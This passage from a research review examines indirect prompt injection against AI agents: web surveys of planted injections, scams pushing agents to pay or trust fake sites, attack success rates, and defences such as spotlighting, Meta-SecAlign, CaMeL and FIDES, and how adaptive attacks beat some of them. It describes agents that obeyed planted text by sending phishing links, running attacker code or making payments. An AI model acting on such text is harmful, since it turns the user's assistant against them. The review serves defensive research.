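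The study tested only embedding search, which ranks documents by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Many systems also match keywords or use a second model to reorder the results. The study's success rates are not estimates for a commercial web search engine, which an attacker would have to influence in other ways.

Retrieval did not guarantee compliance either. In tests on real emails, a GPT-4o agent retrieved the planted email in every run for two different attack goals, but it sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92% of runs and gave an answer dictated by the attacker in only 2%. In a multi-agent system, GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 72 to 80% of runs, compared with 2 to 4% when it worked alone. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code never saw the email and trusted the code because it came from another agent.

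Wording can affect both whether text is retrieved and whether the model follows it, and a change that improves one may not improve the other. Chang and colleagues compared their planted emails with the bare instruction placed directly in the context. For GPT-4o-mini working alone, the emails' added wording raised the rate of code execution from 4% to between 22 and 26%. In the multi-agent system, the rate fell from 54% to between 36 and 42%. Each figure comes from 50 runs, and results varied considerably between repetitions, so the decrease may be due to chance.

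### Injections on the public web

The attackers in these studies were researchers who could repeat their experiments. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for injections by other people in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They scanned 1.2 billion addresses, as mentioned in the first section, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

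About 54% of the affected pages carried the injected text in HTTP headers, which are lines of information that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display. Including other hidden places, about 87% of the injections were invisible to an ordinary visitor. Khodayari and colleagues describe the headers and the early parts of pages as strategic positions for "early ingestion", chosen to influence later processing.

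The evidence for that motive is the header's early position. Headers come first in every web response, so anyone who uses one will appear to have chosen an early position, whatever their reason. A site's operator might prefer a header because it leaves the visible page unchanged, or because a single server setting can cover many pages. The survey can't show whether operators chose headers for reasons like these or to exploit the way models use their context.

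An experiment in the same study gives little reason to think that headers are a good place for influencing a model. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each with a different injection, in four forms:

| Form of the page | Followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Browser snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

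Only the raw response contains the headers. Models followed the injection in two or three of 1,300 runs. Many of the 1,300 runs failed because the response was too long for the model, but excluding them raises the rate only to about 0.3%. A system that gives its model only the text of a page would not pass on the headers.

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of markup that would have shown an instruction was hidden. This is plausible, but the four forms also differ in which text they contain. The researchers chose the injections at random, so some were probably in headers or comments that are lost in conversion to plain text. The 3.9% rate therefore depends on whether an injection reached the model as well as whether the model obeyed it, and may understate how often models obeyed the injections they read.

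Small open models followed 8.0% of the plain-text injections, while closed commercial models followed 0.6% of injections across all four forms. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

### Who plants the text

In the Common Crawl part of the survey, 80.6% of the injections came from the sites' own operators and only 1.8% from users, in places such as comments and forum posts. A person who can only leave a comment can't set a header, so the popularity of headers partly reflects who had access to them.

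Many people wrote these injections for purposes other than taking over an assistant working on someone's task. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt automated processing, typically by asking for meaningless output. About 4,100 were meant to restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, about 3,100 to expose automated visitors, and only 13 to extract secrets. An injection could belong to more than one group. Spoiling the output may be enough for a site owner who wants to keep scrapers out, but a thief needs the agent to carry out a particular action.

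The survey's method also shaped these results. The researchers searched for known phrases, many of which tell a model to drop its instructions, and this helps explain why 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task. They accepted every match in a header as genuine but checked matches elsewhere, which may have raised the headers' share. A single template accounted for about half of the affected hosts, so the 54% doesn't mean that thousands of people independently chose headers as the best place.

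The measure of visibility has a similar weakness. One test counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines. Much pale grey text on ordinary websites would be counted as hidden even though most visitors could read it. Low contrast alone is therefore not evidence that someone meant to hide the text, but the many injections in headers, comments and metadata still support the finding that most were invisible.

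Google searched several editions of the same archive, using Gemini to sort possible injections and people to check the results. Most of the injections were harmless pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could be very few pages.

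Neither survey covers most social media or pages behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues also point out that a site could show an injection only to particular AI agents and send a normal page to everyone else, including the archive. Both surveys could therefore miss the most careful attackers.

### Scams aimed at agents

Individual cases give more evidence of what attackers want. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), a report by the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns. In the first, attackers used a fake documentation page for a Python library to tell coding agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. In the second, attackers imitated the site of DeBank, which tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to treat the fake site as the real one.

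Both sites used keywords to rank higher in search results, which helped deliver the instructions, and both hid those instructions, at least from people. The first site still showed human visitors the same payment options, so the scam itself was visible to them.

It is less clear whether the placement was also meant to influence the model. The first site put its payment demand in structured metadata, which is meant to help search engines interpret a page. Zscaler suggests that agents may give such metadata more weight than ordinary page text, though this can vary between agents, and it did not compare the two. Mou and colleagues found that injections in tool results succeeded less often when the results were in a structured format. Their material was different, but their finding does not support the idea that structure makes an instruction more persuasive.

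Zscaler tested both sites on 26 models. Four models made the payment on the first site: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test agent had a payment tool and no spending limit, so the result shows that the scam could work but not how often it did. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page asked for and may have come from earlier scams.

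Two models wrongly accepted the fake DeBank site. GPT-5.4 did so when the context included other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when the fake site was the only source. No model accepted it when the official site was also in the context, and an attacker who writes the fake page doesn't control whether the assistant also reads the official one. Zscaler reports no test of the same page without the hidden instructions, so the models may have accepted it because it was a convincing imitation rather than because of the hidden instructions.

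Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a more elaborate attempt in December 2025. A page selling fake military glasses contained 24 injections aimed at AI systems that check advertisements. Its creator had hidden them in many ways and labelled some of the methods in the page's code. These labels are rare direct evidence of a deliberate choice, but they describe ways to hide text, not ways to make a model more likely to obey it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

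Earlier cases were mostly less ambitious. Unit 42 mentions requests in CVs to hire the applicant and attempts to manipulate reviews of academic papers. In both cases, the attacker's aim determines where the text goes, because the applicant's CV or the author's paper is the document being assessed. Email gives outsiders a similar opening. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, in which a malicious email caused an assistant to leak sensitive data without any action by the user. The inbox was useful to the attacker because a stranger could write to it and the assistant could read it, wherever the text appeared in the context.

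### Control without reliable prediction

An attacker has nearly full control over wording. Control over placement depends on access and is rarely complete, because other people decide what else the assistant reads and in what order. This supports the first half of the fifth premise much more strongly for an attacker who owns a website or repository than for one who can only leave a comment.

There is only weak evidence that a theory of how models retrieve text helps attackers choose placement and wording in practice. Past results helped Guo and colleagues choose an attack surface, but they had already tested the same model, and the advantage shrank when the attack's goal changed. An attacker with a copy of the target system could test what works and would have little need for such a theory. Without a copy, an attacker has to guess the model, the search system and the surrounding documents,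 and the effect of position may reverse when the wording changes. There is no evidence in the real cases that an attacker chose a position because of how models use their context.

However, an attack can do harm without being predictable. Whoever wrote the fake advertisement seems to have tried many versions at once, and a page on the open web can get thousands of visits. If 10,000 assistants read the tomato article and 0.2% of them obeyed the planted sentence, the attack would succeed 20 times. At 3.9%, it would succeed 390 times. Knowing how to get the higher rate would help an attacker a great deal, but even the lower rate might be worth the effort if the attacker wanted money instead of a flower.

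## Defences that mark where text comes from

The software that fetches the tomato article has a reliable record of where the article came from, even if the model later mistakes a sentence in it for the user's request. Provenance marking uses that record. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) sort defences by whether they act on the model's input, the model itself or the system around it. Developers can mark provenance in all three places. In the input, the marks are extra characters that the model reads along with the article. In the model, they are roles or vectors that it learns during training to treat differently. In the surrounding software, they are labels that determine which actions the program will carry out, regardless of how the model interprets the text.

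### Marks in the text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to mark outside text, each explained in the system prompt. Delimiting puts one symbol before the tomato article and another after it. Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, including those in the flower sentence. Encoding converts the whole article into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

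Tests of these methods used 1,000 artificial documents, each with a planted request to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. A written warning alone had almost no effect. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well.

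These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and the attacks were simple. The scoring also counted an attack as a success only if the keyword replaced the whole answer, so an assistant that summarised the tomato article and then added a flower would have been scored as resisting the attack. Hines and colleagues report similar trends under a looser definition of success.

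They advised against delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can write them into the planted text. For datamarking, they suggested choosing a new marker at random for each request. If the marker has *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker has a $1/N^k$ chance of guessing it. With five characters from a set of 30, the chance is about one in 24 million.

Hines and colleagues said they did not clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a partial explanation, based on tests in which developers inserted markers into emails every eight characters. The markers worked mainly by changing how the planted request broke up into tokens, which made the model less likely to react to it. Spotlighting may therefore work more by garbling the request than by identifying who wrote it.

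Datamarking probably affects whether a model follows instructions in the marked text more than it affects the model's internal retrieval. It did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests, including one that required finding answers in a passage, so the model could evidently still find information in marked text.

Marking text can corrupt the data an agent works with. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences, alone and in combination, on agents running AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then traced individual failures in further runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one failure, spotlighting added its marker to a file's ID number. The agent passed the altered number to a tool, which reported that the file did not exist. In another, the marker made a short title long enough to trigger a second defence, which deleted part of the title as a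 suspected command. The agent then copied the damaged title into the user's file.

In the main tests with Gemini, delimiters worked better when combined with a filter that removes tools the task doesn't need. Together they cut the attack success rate from 13.3% to 0.4%, while the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack fell only from 80.0% to 77.5%. The filter may account for much of the improvement, since with delimiters alone the agent completed 48.3% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 63.8% with no defence. Attacks designed for the combination succeeded 8.0% of the time against it and 18.0% of the time against an undefended agent. An automated attacker with five attempts per task succeeded at least once against each of the three combinations it was tried on.

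### Training the model to respect roles

A model may ignore a mark it hasn't been trained to use, so several defences change the training. The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024, trains a model to follow the higher-ranking source when two instructions conflict. The model should therefore follow the user's request over a conflicting one in the tomato article.

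StruQ, another method from 2024, gives outside text a separate channel. As Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-SecAlign*, the developer's software puts the article in a message type reserved for untrusted data and ensures that nothing in the article can end that message early. Further training teaches the model to take instructions only from trusted messages.

SecAlign keeps the separate channel but trains the model on pairs of answers. For the tomato article, the input *x* would be the user's request and the article with the flower sentence in it. The preferred answer $y_w$ would be an ordinary summary, and the rejected answer $y_l$ would be the name of a flower. Training minimises

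$$-\log \frac{r_w^{\beta}}{r_w^{\beta} + r_l^{\beta}}$$

The ratio $r_w$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer for input *x*, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The ratio $r_l$ is the same for the rejected answer, and β sets the strength of the comparison. The two models are identical when training starts, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β set to 1, doubling the probability of the summary and halving the probability of the flower would lower the loss to about 0.22.

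This formula doesn't refer to the source of the text, so a model can lower the loss by learning any rule that separates the two answers. SecAlign was meant to teach the model about sources, but it always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, and Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's first step, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and one model given such a request returned an empty answer.

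Their improved version, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. This change alone raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. Meta-SecAlign also takes its example answers from the original model instead of an older one, so that training does not change the model's style unnecessarily. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

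| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP, tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| SEP (text tasks), attack success | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| AlpacaFarm (text tasks), adaptive attack success | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect security score on AgentDojo means little, because the agent completed only 6.2% of its tasks and rarely did anything. Shilov and colleagues reported a much higher completion rate, 67.0%, for SecAlign on the same Llama model, perhaps because they used a different version of the defence. Meta-SecAlign's gain in usefulness is unusual, because the undefended Llama model often failed to call a tool or got stuck in a loop, and the training happened to reduce both problems. On Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, Meta-SecAlign cut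 the attack success rate from 26.7% to 2.2% but slightly lowered task completion, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

Meta-SecAlign training appears to make the model less likely to carry out commands in the text, while leaving it able to read and work with them. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked the Llama model to rephrase sentences that were commands, it did so correctly 19.8% of the time before the training and 78.9% afterwards.

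The training offers much less protection against an attacker who adapts to it, as the last row of the table shows. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated a combination of StruQ and the instruction hierarchy every time. Twelve other defences without formal guarantees failed about as easily.

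A low attack rate in commercial models can also depend heavily on the test. GPT-5 followed 0.2% of the injections in AgentDojo but 52.6% of those in SEP, which adds stray instructions to ordinary text tasks. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 2.3% and 74.6%. The models may have memorised familiar attacks, an effect that Ye and colleagues describe.

### The same defence in long documents

Most tests of these defences use short texts. *LongPIBench*, from August 2026, tests them on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. It covers four tasks, and the attacker has a different goal in each:

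- reviewing a research paper, where the attacker wants a high score
- screening a CV, where the attacker wants the candidate shortlisted
- summarising an email thread, where the attacker wants a link in the summary
- reviewing a change to some code, where the attacker wants it approved

Each task has a synthetic dataset and a real one, making eight in total. GPT-5 wrote 100 synthetic documents for each task, section by section. The real documents include 100 papers rejected by a machine learning conference, CVs from a job site, code reviews from GitHub and emails from the energy company Enron.

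The researchers tested six preventive defences on Llama-3.1-8B, including Meta-SecAlign, for which they used the published 8-billion-parameter version. They put each document in the channel that Meta-SecAlign reserves for untrusted data, so the model had the mark it was trained to respect. These are the attack success rates:

| Task | No defence, synthetic | Delimiters, synthetic | Meta-SecAlign, synthetic | Meta-SecAlign, real |
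|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 97% | 90% | 40% | 42% |
| Code review | 94% | 93% | 71% | 100% |

On three older benchmarks with short texts, the same version of Meta-SecAlign had attack success rates of 0%, 1% and 0%. On the real CVs, it did worse than no defence, since the undefended model shortlisted the attacker's candidate only 42% of the time. The code review figures somewhat overstate the attacks' success, because the model with Meta-SecAlign approved over a fifth of the changes even without an attack.

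The old benchmarks and the new one differ in more than length. The paper is inconsistent about which attack wording it used for the comparison, and a more persuasive wording might explain part of the gap. A further test avoids this problem by using the same attack and the same paper under review, and varying only how much of that paper the model sees. With Meta-SecAlign, the attack never succeeded when the model saw only the abstract, succeeded 2% of the time when the model saw two more sections, and reportedly succeeded 78% of the time when the model saw the full paper. The 78% is doubtful because it matches the average across all four tasks, while the main results give 100% for paper reviews, but either number would be a steep rise.

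The researchers also moved the planted text within the synthetic documents, but only for the undefended model:

| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

Position made a large difference only in code review. In two of the tasks, the attack succeeded in almost every position, so position could make little difference. The test also can't show whether Meta-SecAlign is weaker against planted text in some positions than in others, which matters because its training examples had planted text only at the beginning or end of the data.

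Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found some evidence that the middle is not a weak spot in itself. They blended two to ten planted requests into each of about 11,000 news articles and tested the 70-billion-parameter version. The attack success rate fell from 52.9% to zero with the defence. But news articles are much shorter than research papers. Nobody has reported results for the larger model on *LongPIBench*, so the failure on long documents could be specific to the smaller model.

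*LongPIBench* suggests two possible causes, and both could apply. The signal that the text is untrusted might weaken in a long context, or the relative positions of the user's instruction and the planted one might affect which has more influence. Meta-SecAlign puts its mark at the boundaries of the message, so a planted sentence in a long paper can be thousands of tokens away from it. If distance is the problem, marking every token should help.

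### Marks that text cannot imitate

The main objection to marks of this kind comes from Ye and colleagues' role probes, in which text that sounded like a user kept most of its user score under a tool tag. If style can outweigh a tag, a model may obey the flower sentence even when it is correctly tagged. One reply is to put the mark where an attacker's words can't affect it.

Two methods do this in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Instructional segment embedding, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, adds a learned vector for the source of the text. Token *t* then enters the model as

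$$h_t = E(x_t) + S(r_t)$$

where $E(x_t)$ is the usual vector for the word and $S(r_t)$ is the vector for its source, such as the user or a web page. ASIDE, also from 2025, has no added vector and instead rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees. With either method, the word "write" enters the model as one vector in the user's request and a different one in the tomato article. The attacker chooses the words $x_t$, but the application sets the source $r_t$.

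This rules out forgery, which was only part of the problem. In Day and colleagues' tests of coding agents, the software had already turned imitation role tags into ordinary tokens, but the agent still obeyed some of the text that contained them. A model also has to learn to give the source vector more weight than the style of the text, and training does little to teach this if the two always agree. Shilov and colleagues' attention gates also use source labels that an attacker can't alter, yet an attacker with full access to the model defeated them half the time.

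Kolluri and colleagues therefore group instructional segment embedding with the defences that offer no guarantee. Marking every token might still help with long documents, because the flower sentence would be marked wherever it appeared. *LongPIBench* did not test either method.

### Labels that software enforces

The reply is stronger when software enforces the label, because the protection no longer depends on what the model makes of it. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the tomato article and email the summary to their sister:

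1. A planner model reads the user's request, but not the article, and writes a short program that fetches the page, gets a summary and sends the email.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the article and stores it in a variable whose contents the planner never sees.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the article and writes the summary. It has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter tags the summary with its sources and with the people who may read it.
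5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter passes the action, its inputs and their tags to a policy, which allows or blocks the action.

If a sentence in the article asked for the user's other emails, it would not reach the planner, so it could not add a step to the program. It could reach the quarantined model, which might obey it but could only produce text. In the equation for attack success, delivery to the planner is zero. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, without changing how either model retrieves information or what it tends to obey.

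Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a similar system called FIDES and describe its labels more formally. Each piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). If the system makes *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* is the join of the other two:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \quad \text{with } T \sqcup U = U$$

The summary of the tomato article is untrusted because the article is. A second label lists who may read the data. When a text combines two sources, only people on both lists may read it. If Ann and Ben may read a calendar, and Ben and Carol may read some notes, only Ben may read a text based on both.

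FIDES checks these labels before each action. One policy permits an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if both the decision to take it and its details are trusted. Another permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Developers can also set finer rules. For the email to the sister, a policy could require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body.

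*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models systems of this kind mathematically and proves that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value labelled as trusted. If the labels are correct, an attacker can't get around this by rewording the injected text or moving it.

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner causes a problem because the right action sometimes depends on that text. For example, the user might ask for a calendar entry only if the article recommends sowing tomatoes outdoors. In CaMeL, the article can affect which of the planner's prewritten steps run, but it can't add new ones. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, which limits the article's influence on the plan to one bit. Its planner can also read the whole article, but it then loses permission to take actions that require a trusted context.

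### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates here are simple averages over the benchmark's four environments:

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

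In FIDES, hiding untrusted text from the planner stopped most of the attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest. An ordinary agent with the same checks was just as secure but completed fewer tasks, because once a single untrusted web page or email entered its context, the checks blocked many later actions. FIDES was still over a third less useful than an ordinary agent without the checks. A stronger model reduced the loss in some environments. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

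The labels in this test were better than a developer could expect in practice, because Costa and colleagues knew in advance where the attacks would be. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The counts of zero successful attacks also depend on what counts as an attack. The benchmark recorded a few successes against the agents with policy checks, but the researchers removed these after inspecting them. Some were actions that the policy had blocked or permitted, and others changed only the agent's text output.

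Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Chen, Li and colleagues found that, when not under attack, an agent with CaMeL completed only 30.0% of its tasks, compared with 80.0% for the undefended agent, and used almost five times as many tokens. They tested 40 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is not a strong model by current standards. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents and found that the loss of usefulness tended to shrink as models improved, and was modest for the strongest ones. The planner has to write a correct program without seeing the data, which may be especially hard for weaker models.

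Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to agents that use labels, because many real agents without labels ask the user to approve every consequential action. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without asking for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3%, FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, their own version of FIDES, completed 59.1%. Prudentia gives its planner information about the labels and policies so that the planner can take them into account.

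Prudentia did best on WASP, where agents use copies of Reddit and GitLab. Injections diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every setting. But the user's tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, and an agent can do either without reading any untrusted text. Summarising the tomato article is harder to protect, because some model has to read the article.

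### What enforcement leaves open

The flower sentence would get past CaMeL and FIDES. The quarantined model reads the whole article, and if it follows the sentence, the summary ends with the name of a flower. FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless by default, so its policy would allow the summary. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, an email that tells the model to write an empty summary. A policy could block the sending of any text based on untrusted sources, but then the assistant couldn't email anyone a summary of a web page.

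A false summary can do as much harm as an unwanted action if the user acts on it. An assistant that reviews research papers has no dangerous tools, and the attacker in *LongPIBench* wants only a higher score. The model has to read the paper to judge it, so preventing this attack depends on what the model obeys or believes. Labels could warn the user that the score rests on untrusted text, but the same warning would apply to every honest review.

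Labels also leave some information unprotected. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers data that flows directly, but not what an observer can infer from the order of the agent's actions. If an assistant books a hospital appointment after reading a private message, the booking reveals something about the message. Blocking every such inference would make most agents useless. The guarantee also assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover a malicious tool description or a planner that misinterprets the request.

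The software must also implement the rules correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python that still has features that make information flow hard to analyse. CaMeL also checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant action, so a long task can fail at its last step. CaMeLoT therefore checks the program before it runs and sends any violation back to the planner for correction.

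Labels can also get lost when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gets records from a database agent and asks a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. Text planted in the database could not change the plans of the first two agents. But the summary lost its label when the coordinator put it into its written request to the messaging agent, so the attacker did not need to imitate one. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, and its planner added a step that sent the data to an outsider.

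Sending instructions and data through separate channels fixed the problem. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL independently, and 0% with the separate channels. Ordinary attacks therefore seldom exploited the gap left when agents used CaMeL independently, though an attacker who knew about it might do so more often.

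When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask the user to decide. Frequent requests may lead people to approve without looking. Prudentia reduces these requests by letting the user endorse a source once, for example an email with ten tasks, instead of approving each action. Endorsement changes the source's label from untrusted to trusted and lets the planner read the text. If a user endorsed the tomato article without noticing the sentence near the bottom, the planner would read that sentence as trusted text.

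## Defences that arrange the context

The assistant's developer can't edit the website's tomato article, but does decide what the model reads and in what order. Some defences leave the injected flower sentence in the context and strengthen the user's request by moving or repeating it. Others delete the sentence, or have a separate model read the article. A sentence left in the context still competes with the request, so the model may follow it if it is worded more persuasively. Deleting the sentence prevents this, provided the software deletes the right text.

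### Putting the request last

If the user's request comes after the article, it is the most recent text when the model starts to answer. That should help if models favour recent text.

Order can matter a lot even when nobody is attacking. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared prompts that kept the instruction next to the question with prompts that moved it ahead of the input. On two single-sentence classification tests, moving the instruction lowered accuracy by up to tens of percentage points. It made no difference on reasoning tests, perhaps because a longer question makes clear what the model should do. In long documents, *MGAL* found that models did better on the parts nearest the instruction, so a request at the end of a long article may help least with the article's opening.

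Training can also undermine the defence of putting the user's request last. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with the original SecAlign had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, so for those models the end would be the worst place for the request.

Moving the request to the end of the context adds no tokens. But in an agent, every new tool result goes after the request, so the developer has to add it again.

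### Repeating the request

Developers call it sandwiching when they place outside text between two copies of the request. The injected text stays in the context and is not weakened, but it now competes with a more recent copy of the request.

In *Robustness via Referencing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested sandwiching on 900 questions about short passages, each with a planted instruction. With GPT-4.1, it cut the success rate of a plain injection from 28.6% to 9.9%, and that of the strongest attack from 98.3% to 16.2%. With the small Llama 3 8B, the strongest attack still succeeded 49.9% of the time, down from 86.7% without the defence. A general reminder to follow the original instructions was much less reliable than restating the task, and with Llama 3.1 8B it raised the success rate of the plain injection from 64.4% to 80.7%.

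The results for agents are weaker. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) repeated the user's task after outside content and measured the effect on two open models. With Nemotron-3-Nano, attack success fell from 26.7% to 7.0% on one benchmark and from 11.7% to 6.3% on AgentDojo. With Gemma 4 12B, it fell only from 39.5% to 34.1% on AgentDojo and rose slightly, from 53.4% to 56.1%, on AgentDyn.

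Repetition also made the agents worse at some ordinary work. On a test of tool use over several turns of conversation, Gemma's score fell from 57.0 to 33.0 with no attack present. Nemotron's score on workplace tasks fell from 21.3 to 12.9. This may be because the agent mistakes the repeated request for a new one and starts again, but Dhouib and colleagues did not test this.

All of those attacks were set in advance. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to revise each attack over up to 12 rounds, and sandwiching still cut the success rate roughly in half on three agent benchmarks. Sandwiching also lowered the agents' scores on their normal tasks by 7 to 13 points and used 9 to 22% more tokens.

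A standing security rule similarly adds trusted text without removing the hostile text. In the tests of coding agents, one such rule more than halved attack success.

### Making the model name its instruction

In *Robustness via Referencing*, Chen and colleagues noticed that models sometimes announced an injection before obeying it, for instance by saying that they were turning to the second instruction. The models could evidently tell the two instructions apart even while following both. The defence they built on this observation has three steps:

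1. Software splits the outside text into short lines and puts a numbered tag in front of each. The user's request gets its own line and tag.
2. The prompt asks the model to write down, for every instruction it carries out, the tag, the instruction and then the response.
3. Software deletes every response that doesn't carry the tag of the user's request.

In the tomato example, the model might label the summary with the tag of the request, and the name of the flower with the tag of a line near the end of the article. The injected text still competes with the request, and the model may even follow it, but the software would discard the flower's name and show the user only the summary.

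With three small models, no attack in the question-answering tests succeeded more than 7.0% of the time. With GPT-4.1, the strongest attack succeeded 1.2% of the time, far less often than with sandwiching. Splitting the text into lines did not by itself account for the improvement. The defence lowered accuracy on a sentiment test by an average of 1.5 points and slightly raised it in most of the question-answering tests. The defence depends on the model keeping to the format. Without two worked examples in the prompt, some models got the format wrong, so the software deleted correct answers.

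An attacker who knew the tag of the user's request could ask the model to put that tag on the injected response. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the tag at random for each request. They tested this version against standard attacks, and consider attacks tailored to the defence impractical because developers rarely publish the details of their systems.

Even a secret tag would not stop every injection, because some injections change the answer to the user's own request. If planted text raises the score a model gives a research paper, the score still carries the correct tag. The experiments also covered only text answers. An agent's software would have to check the tag before running a tool, because a sent email can't be recalled.

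### Removing irrelevant passages

A filter can drop passages irrelevant to the request before the model reads them. This should reduce distraction, and Nemotron did answer more questions when researchers gave it only the passages it had ranked most relevant. But Lee and colleagues report that context engineering (selecting and arranging what a model reads) did not make models robust to distractors.

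A more basic problem is that the injection may be in the passage the user needs. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. The assistant can't assess the applicant without reading the CV.

Wang and colleagues built this distinction into their benchmark. They call the attacker a participant if the task depends on the attacker's text, as with a CV or an invoice, and a bystander if the agent merely comes across that text. For participants, they count a request as an attack only if it goes beyond what the author is entitled to decide. For example, an applicant may claim to be an expert, but telling the recruiter to hire them counts as an attack.

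Of the 183 attacks, 94 were in text that the task required and 89 were in other text. Even a perfect relevance filter could therefore remove fewer than half of them. That split reflects how the researchers generated the attacks, so it isn't an estimate of where real attacks appear. On AppWorld, a benchmark for personal assistants, attacks in the two kinds of text had similar average success rates.

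Relevance filters can also delete what the task needs. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen and colleagues combined a relevance filter with a tool that paraphrases outside text. The combination cut attack success only from 13.3% to 11.3%, while the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 80.0% to 50.0%.

### Cleaning tool results

A cleaner examines each tool result and removes anything that looks like an instruction to the agent. The agent never sees an injection that the cleaner removes, but it reads one that the cleaner misses just as it would have without the defence. The cleaner is usually a language model too, so it has the same difficulty telling instructions from data.

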